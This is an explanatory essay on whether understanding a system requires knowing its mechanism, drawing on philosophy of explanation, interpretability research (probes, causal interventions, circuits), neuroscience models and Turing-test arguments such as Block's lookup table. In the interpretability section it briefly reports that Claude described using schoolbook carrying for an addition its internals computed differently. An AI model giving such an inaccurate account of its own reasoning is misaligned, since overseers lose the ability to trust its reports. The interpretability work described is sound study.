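# Does Understanding a System Require Recovering Its Underlying Mechanism?

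## What is the difference between predicting a system and understanding it?

Predicting a system means saying correctly what it will do. Understanding it, in the everyday sense, means seeing how its parts fit together well enough to say what would happen if something about it changed. People often have both, but they can have one without the other, and philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what understanding requires beyond prediction. This disagreement now bears on the practical questions of whether machines that predict people understand them and whether people understand the machines they have built.

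In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate the disagreement with two small programs that take a number of seconds and return how far a dropped object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains only a table of times and the distance measured for each. EQUATION instead computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

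The formula loses marks because it ignores air resistance. Suppose, for illustration, that a ball can fall no faster than 40 metres per second through air, that the table has entries for whole seconds only, and that the examiner accepts any answer within half a metre. After 3 seconds the ball has fallen 40.6 metres. LOOK-UP returns this from its table, while EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 44.1 metres, which is wrong. After 1.5 seconds the ball has fallen 10.8 metres. EQUATION returns 11.0, which is close enough, but LOOK-UP returns nothing because nobody measured a drop of 1.5 seconds. Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring entries, 4.9 metres at 1 second and 18.9 at 2, would give 11.9, which is over a metre too far because falling objects speed up. The scores therefore depend heavily on which times the examiner picks, since LOOK-UP would get full marks if they were all whole seconds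 and zero if none were.

Chen and colleagues then imagine two scientists who agree on every fact about the two programs but rank them differently. Dr Benchmark thinks that doing well on the test is at least part of understanding falling objects, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode ranks EQUATION higher because the formula captures how distance depends on time, which the table at best leaves implicit. A bigger test wouldn't obviously settle the disagreement, because Dr Decode never thought it was about the score.

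### Evidence of understanding, and understanding itself

The two scientists disagree about whether performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. A fever is evidence of an infection, and a doctor who can find the infection some other way may ignore the thermometer. Winning a race, on the other hand, consists in crossing the line first, and no hidden fact about the runner's muscles could change who won. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Potts, Icard and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction when it separates what understanding is (metaphysics) from how anyone could reliably tell that a model has it (epistemology).

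A high score on the bar exam for lawyers is good evidence that a person understands the law, because people who score well also tend to have the knowledge and general ability that the exam samples. That link may not hold for a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. If it doesn't, the same score is weaker evidence. In both cases the score is only evidence of legal understanding, so it can be checked against other evidence.

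On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, such as making predictions, solving problems or answering "what if" questions. A system's internal workings matter only through their effect on performance. Someone can hold this view without accepting Dr Benchmark's ranking, because an ability covers more than a test score measures. Researchers who build benchmarks usually care about generalisation, meaning correct performance on cases unlike those in a system's training data, and a test of generalisation favours EQUATION, which can handle times such as 1.5 and 1.51 seconds. But it is hard to specify which ability EQUATION has. It does well where air hardly matters, so its ability could be with falling objects in general or with medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests narrow the choice but can't fully settle it, because any real ability covers cases that nobody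 has tried.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who faces this difficulty. She has a perplexing case and a model that scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses. To apply that record to her patient, she has to decide which past cases resemble this one. But which cases are relevantly similar depends on the causal structure of the disease, which is what she was hoping to learn from the model.

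On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal representations or algorithms. This account implies Dr Decode's ranking, even for a set of questions on which both programs give identical answers. Researchers who hold this view often look for a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. The system must use the representation because merely having it may not be enough for understanding. If a scan showed that a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying the law, most of us would hesitate to say that the student understands it. Some philosophers therefore require both the right internal representations or algorithms and successful performance.

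Either account could also require a certain causal history. A therapy program that reached its present state by talking with Alex might then count as understanding Alex, but not a near-double of Alex whom it has never met. Another possible requirement is experience, in which case nothing that has never felt grief could fully understand a grieving person.

The model-based account owes an explanation of why a formula is a better thing to have inside than a table. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers one in terms of length. Let L(D) be the number of bits it takes to list the data D outright, L(H) the bits it takes to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the bits it still takes to fill in the data given H. The hypothesis offers real compression only if

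L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

The formula for falling distance fits on one line no matter how many drops someone records, leaving only corrections for air resistance to add. A table needs a new row for every drop, so it is no shorter than the data.

Freeborn adds that compression alone isn't enough. An image classifier that labels an animal a cow because there is grass behind it has also found a short rule, but the rule fails when the cow is on a beach. Grass is a surface correlation, a regularity that supports prediction in familiar cases but does not reflect what generates the data. EQUATION does better than that, but it describes only how distance depends on time, not why masses attract. Theories of scientific explanation differ on whether a law is enough without a mechanism (the parts, activities and organisation that together produce a system's behaviour).

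### Machines understanding people, and people understanding machines

Chen and colleagues recommend writing every claim about understanding as "S understands T" and saying exactly what S and T are.

When the question is whether machines understand people, S is a machine and T is a person, or people in general. Suppose a program has a year of records on one commuter, who boards the 8:10 train every weekday. The rule "she takes the 8:10" predicts her almost perfectly, but it is a surface correlation. Her desire to be at work by nine and her belief that the 8:10 will get her there generate the record. The difference shows when the line closes. She drives if she has heard the news and walks to the station if she hasn't, because people act on their beliefs, whether true or false. A program that tracked her beliefs and wants could predict either response without a record of any earlier closure.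 Psychologists call the corresponding human capacity theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from these.

When we ask whether people understand machines, S is a user, an engineer or a research community, and T is an AI system. A surface correlation here would be a regularity in the system's outputs, such as "it gets two-digit sums right", and the structure beneath would be the computation that produces the sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when its model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, it uses parallel paths, one that approximates the size of the sum and one that fixes its last digit. A memorised addition table or the carrying method taught in schools would give the same answer, and Claude described carrying the 1 when asked how it got 95. In *Understanding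 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models can behave identically on every tested input but run very different computations, and one of the two may depend on a brittle shortcut.

When a machine predicts people, researchers applying the model-based account look inside the machine for something that matches what goes on in a human being. When people study a machine, any understanding is in the people, and the machine's internal workings are what they are trying to understand. Chen and colleagues apply both accounts to this second case too. On a model-based account, an engineer needs a mental model of the network's internal workings, while on an ability-based account she needs to be able to say, by whatever method, how the output would change if the input did.

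### What is inside a neural network

Most of the machines in these disputes are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made by chaining together many simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. In a common design, each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, a unit computes 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 and passes on 2. If the constant were 1 instead, the total would be −1 and the unit would pass on 0.

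The units sit in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. In symbols, layer j computes

xⱼ = σ(Wⱼxⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ),

where xⱼ₋₁ is the list of numbers arriving from the layer before, Wⱼ holds the weights, bⱼ holds the constants and σ is the cut-off at zero. The numbers that flow between layers are the network's internal activity. Weights normally stay put once training is over, while the activity differs with every input. A language model uses more elaborate layers than these, but it works in the same general way: it turns text into numbers, passes them through its layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text.

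A network's weights start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). A training program then runs examples through the network, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times, and a large model has billions of weights. Engineers choose the training rule and the data, but they don't set the weights by hand. After training, they test the network on examples they held back, but they still have to find out how it uses its weights to get the answers right.

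Printing out every weight in a network gives researchers all the numbers but doesn't show which parts do what. Queloz and Beckmann argue that even a complete mathematical description of one pass through a model would not, by itself, reveal whether the model was matching superficial patterns or tracking the structure of its subject. Nor can researchers just examine the neurons one at a time, since a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it, and two of their basic tools are the probe and the causal intervention.

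### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Say they want to find out whether a language model registers the language of its input. They run thousands of English and French sentences through the model, record the activity at one layer, and train the probe to name the language from those numbers alone. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries the information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines "carries" by mutual information:

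I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the sentences are French, the uncertainty about whether a given sentence is French is 1 bit, and activity that always shows whether it is carries the full 1 bit of information.

However, a thing can easily carry information about something it does not represent. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses the information about the streets but not the ink, so on Yetman's view the map represents only the streets. For Yetman, a system's internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.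 A successful probe establishes only the first of these conditions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activity with no causal connection to the network's output.

To test whether a system uses a piece of information, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means altering part of the system to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model could have memorised that answer, or it could have first worked out "Texas" and then looked for the capital of Texas. In the second case, replacing the intermediate step should change the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity corresponding to Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is hard to explain if it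 had memorised the original answer. However, the prompt was short and simple, and even on prompts like that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Interventions can also check probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activity down into separate features and compared the ones a probe relied on with the ones the model relied on. Removing features that both used flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features disturbed the probe's reading but left the model's behaviour unchanged, so the probe had been relying partly on features that the model didn't use.

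For very simple behaviours, researchers can take the method further and isolate a circuit, a subset of a network's components that carries out an identifiable computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a handful of connections that detect the opening mark, record whether it is single or double, and copy that type to the end. This circuit still did the task when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted those few connections. These models are far smaller than the ones people use every day, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

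## Do scientists need a mechanism to understand something?

For much of the twentieth century, the standard answer in philosophy of science was no. On Carl Hempel's view, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances at the time. For example, a scientist can explain why a dropped object fell 19.6 metres by deducing that distance from the law of falling bodies and the fact that the object fell for two seconds.

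Being able to deduce a fact isn't enough to explain it. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow, anyone can deduce that the pole is ten metres tall, but the shadow isn't why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but breaking the barometer wouldn't prevent the storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses both cases to argue that explanation depends more on causes than on the ability to predict.

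### Parts, activities and organisation

Biologists seldom explain things by citing laws. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen found 302 journal articles with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis" in the title, and none with both "law" and "protein synthesis". They take an example from respiration, in which cells store the energy from food in a molecule called ATP. In the last phase, the ratio of oxygen used to ATP made is at most 1:3. Someone could call that a law, but it only describes what happens. The ratio has this limit because the step that forms ATP occurs three times along a chain of reactions that ends in water.

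Mechanists are philosophers who think that explaining a phenomenon usually means describing its mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities, such as cells and molecules, and activities, such as binding and bending, organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. Its worked example is the start of a nerve signal.

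A nerve cell at rest is about 70 millivolts more negative inside than outside. Its membrane contains proteins called channels that can let positively charged sodium ions through. Part of each channel is a corkscrew with evenly spaced positive charges. When a signal arrives, the inside of the membrane becomes less negative, which repels these charges. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Hairpin bends in the protein then move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium flows in because there is more of it outside and the negative interior attracts it. The voltage inside rises to about +50 millivolts.

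Each step in this account brings about the next. Anyone who follows it can work out, for example, that a channel with no charges on its corkscrew would stay shut, because the change in voltage would have nothing to push on. Machamer and colleagues call a description with missing steps a sketch, but they don't require detail at every level. Neurobiologists rarely go on to the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds, because their field takes bonds for granted.

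A mechanism can also be clear but wrong. In 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea of the physicist George Gamow, proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes and that amino acids line up to form a protein by fitting into matching holes. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, hardly differs between species whose DNA differs a great deal, so it could not have the variety of holes the proposal needed. Machamer and colleagues say the proposal still made protein synthesis intelligible, because it described how the process might work. If so, a coherent account of parts isn't enough for understanding how proteins actually form.

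### What if things had been different?

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation has to show how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. The relevant changes are interventions, which alter one thing and can affect the outcome only through that thing. Smashing a barometer, for example, is an intervention that makes no difference to the storm, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Woodward can reach this conclusion without describing the parts of the barometer or the storm.

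Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U covers unknown influences. Suppose that a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre and a₂ is half a centimetre per gram. A gardener who gave the plant three more litres over the season would get a plant 6 centimetres taller, and one who held back 4 grams of fertiliser would lose 2 centimetres. The gardener knows what the height depends on and by how much, but needn't know anything about roots or cells. This knowledge has limits. Pouring all the water on during the last day of the growing season won't produce a giant.

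Getting some answers right isn't enough on this account either. Hitchcock and Woodward take Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², which relates the height of a drop in metres to its time in seconds, and add a term that vanishes at a few chosen heights. If those heights are 5 and 20 metres, the doctored law is

h + (h − 5)(h − 20) = 4.9t².

For a ball dropped from 5 or 20 metres, the extra term is zero and the law gives the right time. From 10 metres, the left-hand side is 10 + 5 × (−10) = −40, which no fall time can match. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that the doctored law explains nothing, even at the heights where it is right, because it fails when the height changes slightly. LOOK-UP, the table of measured falls, has a similar defect, but between its entries it gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

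In this account, a mechanism is valuable because it answers extra questions. A theory of plant physiology would presumably hold under conditions where the gardener's formula fails, so Hitchcock and Woodward count it as a deeper explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, sees a difficulty here. If answering more questions always makes an explanation better, then finer detail is always better, and a description of every molecule in the plant would be better than any explanation a botanist could offer. Few botanists would agree, so something besides the number of answers must count. A natural candidate is whether people can use the answers.

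### Laws, falsehoods and unification

Thermodynamics provides perhaps the best case for understanding without a mechanism. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency that depends only on the temperatures it works between. In modern form,

efficiency ≤ 1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 40% of its heat into work, whether it runs on steam or air. An engineer who took one apart to find out why it never reached 50% would be looking in the wrong place. And Carnot thought that heat was a fluid, which it isn't.

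Scientists also use assumptions they know are false. In an ideal gas, molecules take up no room and never attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, sides with philosophers who think that understanding often comes from such idealisations. A model that copied every feature of the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain.

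The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that understanding comes from unification, so scientists understand more when they can derive more phenomena from fewer patterns of argument. Newton's laws unify tides, planets and falling stones because the same kind of derivation covers them all. This view is close to the idea that understanding is compression. Hitchcock and Woodward object that Kitcher's account rewards the wrong kind of generality. To explain why a stone took two seconds to fall, they want to know how long that stone would have taken from another height, and it doesn't help much to know that the same law also covers Jupiter.

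According to Chirimuuta, Henk de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in rough terms without doing the exact calculation. Carnot's formula meets this test, since anyone who has worked with it can see that a hotter boiler raises the limit on an engine's efficiency. An oracle that made perfect predictions would fail if nobody could grasp how it arrived at them. The result depends on training, so a theory can be intelligible to a physicist but not to anyone else.

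### The mechanists' reply

Mechanists answer that cases like these either leave a gap for a mechanism to fill or rest on a mechanism that scientists already know exists. A famous test is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical spike in a squid's nerve fibre, long before anyone had isolated a sodium channel. They wrote the sodium current as

I = ḡ m³h (V − E).

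Here ḡ is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium, V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which there is no net flow of sodium. The quantities m and h vary between 0 and 1 during the spike. When m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, m³h is 0.1, so the sodium conductance is a tenth of its maximum. Hodgkin and Huxley cubed m because that fitted their measurements.

A physiologist can work out from these equations that removing some of the sodium around the fibre lowers E and shrinks the spike, but the equations don't identify what in the membrane lets sodium through. *Causes without Mechanisms* (2022) argues that the model explains the spike by Woodward's criteria, even though its inventors fitted part of it to data and made false assumptions about the mechanism. Mechanists tend to call it a sketch, and Hodgkin and Huxley themselves warned against treating the equations as more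 than an empirical description.

Much of this disagreement goes away once someone specifies exactly what needs explaining. Siegel and Craver (2023) do this for the ideal gas law in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. The law is pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer and it pops. If the gas warms from 293 to 353 kelvin at roughly constant pressure, its volume increases by 20% according to the law, and with less heat the balloon might not have popped. Siegel and Craver, who are mechanists, accept this as a causal explanation of the popping. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact in symbols, just as saying that a sleeping pill has the power to make people sleepy doesn't explain why it works. To explain the expansion,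 a scientist has to describe something about the molecules, though not everything about them.

So these mechanists have given up the claim that every explanation needs a mechanism, and they seem to be right about the question they still address. The appeal to a mechanism known to exist is weaker. Molecules do underlie Carnot's limit, but Carnot didn't know how, and he could still tell engineers what would and wouldn't improve an engine. If his understanding required only that some mechanism exist, he didn't need to know anything about that mechanism to meet the requirement.

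### Marr's three levels

People who demand a mechanism may mean different things by it. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three ways to describe a system that processes information: by the function it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm.

A device that multiplies whole numbers returns 156 when given 13 and 12. That describes what it computes. It could get the answer by adding up thirteen twelves, or by repeatedly doubling 12 to get 24, 48 and 96, and then adding 96, 48 and 12, because 13 is 8 + 4 + 1. These are different algorithms for the same function, and brass wheels, a silicon chip or a clerk with a pencil could carry out either one.

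At the level of the function, "recover the mechanism" means little more than learning that the device multiplies, and perhaps why multiplication is the right thing for it to do. Siegel and Craver read Marr as valuing such a description mainly because it specifies what needs explaining. At the level of the algorithm, recovering the mechanism means finding the steps. A psychologist might learn something about them by timing the device. If the first number becomes ten times larger, the adding method takes about ten times as long, while the doubling method needs only three or four more rounds. At the level of hardware, recovering the mechanism requires opening the case to see which wheel turns which.

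Marr thought that scientists could study a system's function independently of its hardware. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that others think claims about what a brain computes must be constrained by facts about its parts. Researchers can know every part of an artificial neural network, down to each weight, without knowing the algorithm it runs.

### Better predictions from models nobody can follow

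Chirimuuta argues that in some areas of neuroscience, prediction and understanding used to advance together but no longer do. One of her cases is the motor cortex, a brain region involved in movement. Engineers who build brain-controlled robotic arms need to use the firing of its neurons to infer which way a person intends to move.

For nearly three decades, researchers predicted movement from brain activity with a method that gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds the directions up, weighted by how fast each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the predicted movement is down and slightly left. It is easy to see that more firing from the second neuron would swing the prediction further left. The method wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly and that firing varies with direction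 along a simple cosine curve, but it still worked surprisingly well. A later method kept the simple proportional relationship between firing and movement, and smoothed out noise by using an expectation of where the movement was heading. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to match brain activity to movement with no hypothesis about what the neurons represent. Users reach their targets faster with these networks, but the builders can't say in words how firing rate relates to the predicted movement.

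She finds the same trend in vision. Early models, in which a neuron added up the light from different parts of its patch of the visual field, predicted responses to dots and bars but failed on photographs and films. A network later trained on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images predicted responses to new images. Even a network trained only on visual static did fairly well on natural scenes, so these networks are not lookup tables of memorized responses.

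Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off will last. The old models are both easy to follow and inaccurate because they are little more than sums. The networks are accurate because they capture a far more complicated function. Even if someone wrote that function down, it would have too many terms for a scientist to see at a glance what changing one of them would do. The old models also suggested why a neuron might compute one function and not another, for instance because it would efficiently encode what the eye usually sees. Scientists can't ask that question about a function they haven't extracted from the network. Some neuroscientists have proposed redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, but Chirimuuta thinks that would only change the meaning of the word.

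In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner grant that complicated models are harder to understand. But they deny that scientists who use them must therefore understand the brain less, because understanding a model is different from using it to understand the brain. In their example, five factors produce a behaviour. Bob uses a model with two predictors, which he understands perfectly, but he predicts badly. Alice uses a model with five predictors. She muddles the multipliers and always leaves one predictor out, yet she still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner say Alice understands the behaviour better.

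This is a weak argument against Chirimuuta because it measures understanding by predictive accuracy, and she disputes that accuracy amounts to understanding. Their example from research on working memory is more persuasive. Researchers trained networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Some of the networks had a feature that lets connections change strength for a short time, and others didn't. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the feature coped better with losing connections, and their activity looked more like activity in a primate's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned that this feature makes a difference without having to follow all the arithmetic inside the networks.

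However, those networks were built to test a hypothesis about the brain, while Chirimuuta's argument concerns networks that researchers use only to fit a function. She may be right about the networks she discusses, and Crook and Kästner may be right that neuroscience as a whole needn't suffer. They themselves say that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question.

Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, would rather have a model that predicts who will get dementia than one that explains why people get it. That preference seems reasonable for a family making plans, but a researcher looking for a treatment needs to know what to change. A model can forecast dementia very well from early signs that, like the barometer, have no effect on what follows.

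### The least that understanding requires

Almost everyone in this dispute could accept that understanding something requires, at a minimum, being able to say how it would have turned out if something about it had been different, at least roughly and over some range of changes. The gardener and Carnot meet this requirement, although neither knew the mechanism. It excludes the barometer and the doctored law of falling bodies.

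The mechanists add that someone who wants to know why a dependence holds must look at the parts, and they disagree with Marr's followers about how far down to look. Philosophers also disagree about whether the account a person relies on has to be true or only close enough for the purpose. It is also unclear whether people have to see the answer for themselves or may simply look it up. A scientist can feed a different image to a trained network and get a good prediction of how a neuron would respond to it, without knowing why the prediction is right. Chirimuuta leaves open whether that would count as an explanation even on Woodward's account, because that account can be read as requiring a model to represent explicitly what depends on what.

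## Can behaviour alone prove that a machine understands?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. If the judge can't tell, the machine passes. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that machines can now pass, although Turing had imagined that machines that passed would be "child machines" that people raised like children.

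Turing admitted that his game was unfair to machines. A person who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because their arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might think in its own way without being able to pass for a person. Failing the game would therefore prove little, but Turing thought that passing it would be enough.

In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that Turing may have borrowed his test from René Descartes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes found it inconceivable that a mere machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. He treated this ability as a way to tell people from machines. If a machine had the ability, the same reasoning would seem to count in its favour.

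### Minds as patterns of behaviour

Gilbert Ryle gave a reason to think that behaviour could prove understanding. To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not that some hidden event inside it causes the breaking. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle treated many words about the mind in the same way. To say that a girl understands long division is to say that she would get new sums right, notice a mistake in someone else's working, and so on. Granting all this and still asking whether she really understands would be like watching a glass shatter at a touch and asking whether it is really brittle. This ability-based account applies to machines as easily as to children.

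Dennett's version starts from prediction. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. A woman answers the phone, and her side of the call makes clear that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will pick up some wine. By assuming that the husband has certain beliefs and wants, any human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by tracking a vast number of particles.

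For Dennett, a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even if the description contains some errors. Beliefs and wants are a pattern of this kind in what people do. On this view, if we can reliably predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, then it does want to, in the sense that matters. Freeborn's compression test for formulas is similar, but Dennett applies the idea to a system's behaviour, so nobody has to find anything inside the system.

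### A reply for every remark

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that the right behaviour is never enough. He first rejects tests that rely on a human judge, because whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible people are. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block then offers the behaviourist a better definition without a judge, on which a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. By "intelligent" he means able to think at all, so anything that lacks intelligence in this sense presumably understands nothing.

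This definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A paralysed person still has the capacity to reply sensibly, and so does a clever person who plays dumb. It is also hard to see how something that couldn't think could pretend perfectly that it could. Block describes a machine that does so, for a test that lasts an hour:

1. A typist can produce only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because there are only so many keys and so much time to press them.
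2. A large enough team could therefore, in principle, write out every such conversation in which one side's replies make sense. Block suggests that they write what his Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could use this list to hold any hour-long conversation. When someone types a remark, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random, and prints the next line. It then does the same with everything typed so far.
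4. This machine has the capacity that the definition asks for, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

It follows that the definition is wrong, and that whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on what produced it.

A behaviourist could deny the claim about the toaster. Block defends it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the answer, copies that back to the first board, and so on. Once people know his method, which he got from a comic book, they stop treating his games as evidence that he is good at chess. The table's replies likewise repeat what other people thought of. If it prints a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun in answer to that conversation. Block thinks the table is unintelligent because all it does is search a list, and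 that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

Block's argument excludes only one kind of process, and it doesn't require machines to think as people do. He imagines that humans meet Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then learn that Martian brains work on quite different principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians weren't intelligent.

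### How large the table would be

Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If the judge can open with any of those, the machine needs 10¹⁵ replies ready. The right answer to a second remark depends on the first, so it needs another reply for every pair of remarks, which is 10³⁰ more. For a conversation in which the judge makes k remarks, the table must hold

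10¹⁵ + 10³⁰ + … + 10¹⁵ᵏ ≈ 10¹⁵ᵏ replies.

Four remarks would need 10⁶⁰ replies, which is more than the number of atoms in the solar system. Six would need 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An hour-long test in which each side typed fifty sentences would need about 10⁷⁵⁰. Block's own figure is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ because he counts every possible conversation in full, including everything the machine could have said.

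Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimated that a machine using a stored table of replies could keep up a conversation for less than a minute. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so at 200 words a minute the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times a second. A table for a 40-second conversation wouldn't fit in the universe, even if every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across could store one bit. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he lowered the limit to a few seconds, because a signal also needs time to travel across the table and fetch the reply.

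Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The behaviourist defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a definition fails if there could be a single exception, even in a universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the whole table fits inside a head. This seems right. If intelligence simply were that capacity, no change in physics could separate the two, just as a triangle has three sides in every possible universe.

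But people who test real machines want evidence. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing test still works if a pass only has to be statistical proof of intelligence, not logical proof. Suppose a machine used a table of stored replies that covered one in a million of the ways a conversation might go. A judge who picked remarks at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of staying within the table, so if the machine kept the conversation going, the judge could be nearly certain that it wasn't using one.

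This excludes tables but not every other shortcut. Block points out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match most people might manage with a smaller table and tricks like Weizenbaum's. A machine that converses well for an hour must produce its replies from something far shorter than a list of them, but whether this amounts to understanding remains open.

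### When the conversation outruns the table

A table built for a one-hour test has nothing to print in a second hour, just as LOOK-UP had nothing to return for a fall of 1.5 seconds. So a behaviourist might say that Block's test is badly designed and that the programmers shouldn't know how long it will last.

Block answers that people have a limit too, because they die, and none could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One response is that death interrupts a person's ability to converse, while a lookup table's limit is part of how it works. Block accepts this, because separating an ability from what interrupts it means appealing to internal mechanisms. His reply works well against a strict behaviourist, but less well against someone who only wants to know whether the machine generalises, because the person and the table do behave differently if the test goes on long enough.

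Dennett is closer to this second position than to strict behaviourism. According to Block, Dennett defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that doesn't need exponentially more resources as the task gets longer. Block objects that this puts a condition on what happens inside, which was his own point. He also asks whether the method has to avoid exponential growth altogether or only delay it for long enough. Human beings may not meet the stricter condition, since nobody knows whether brains do, and some version of the table might meet the weaker one.

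In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than the nature of its processes. If he is right, the machine behaves less like a thinking person than Block supposed. Block does address one obvious gap, which is that a table written last year contains nothing about this morning's news. He replies that Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either, but could still think.

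### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and hands back other characters, which Chinese readers find sensible. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer running the program would do but understands none of the Chinese.

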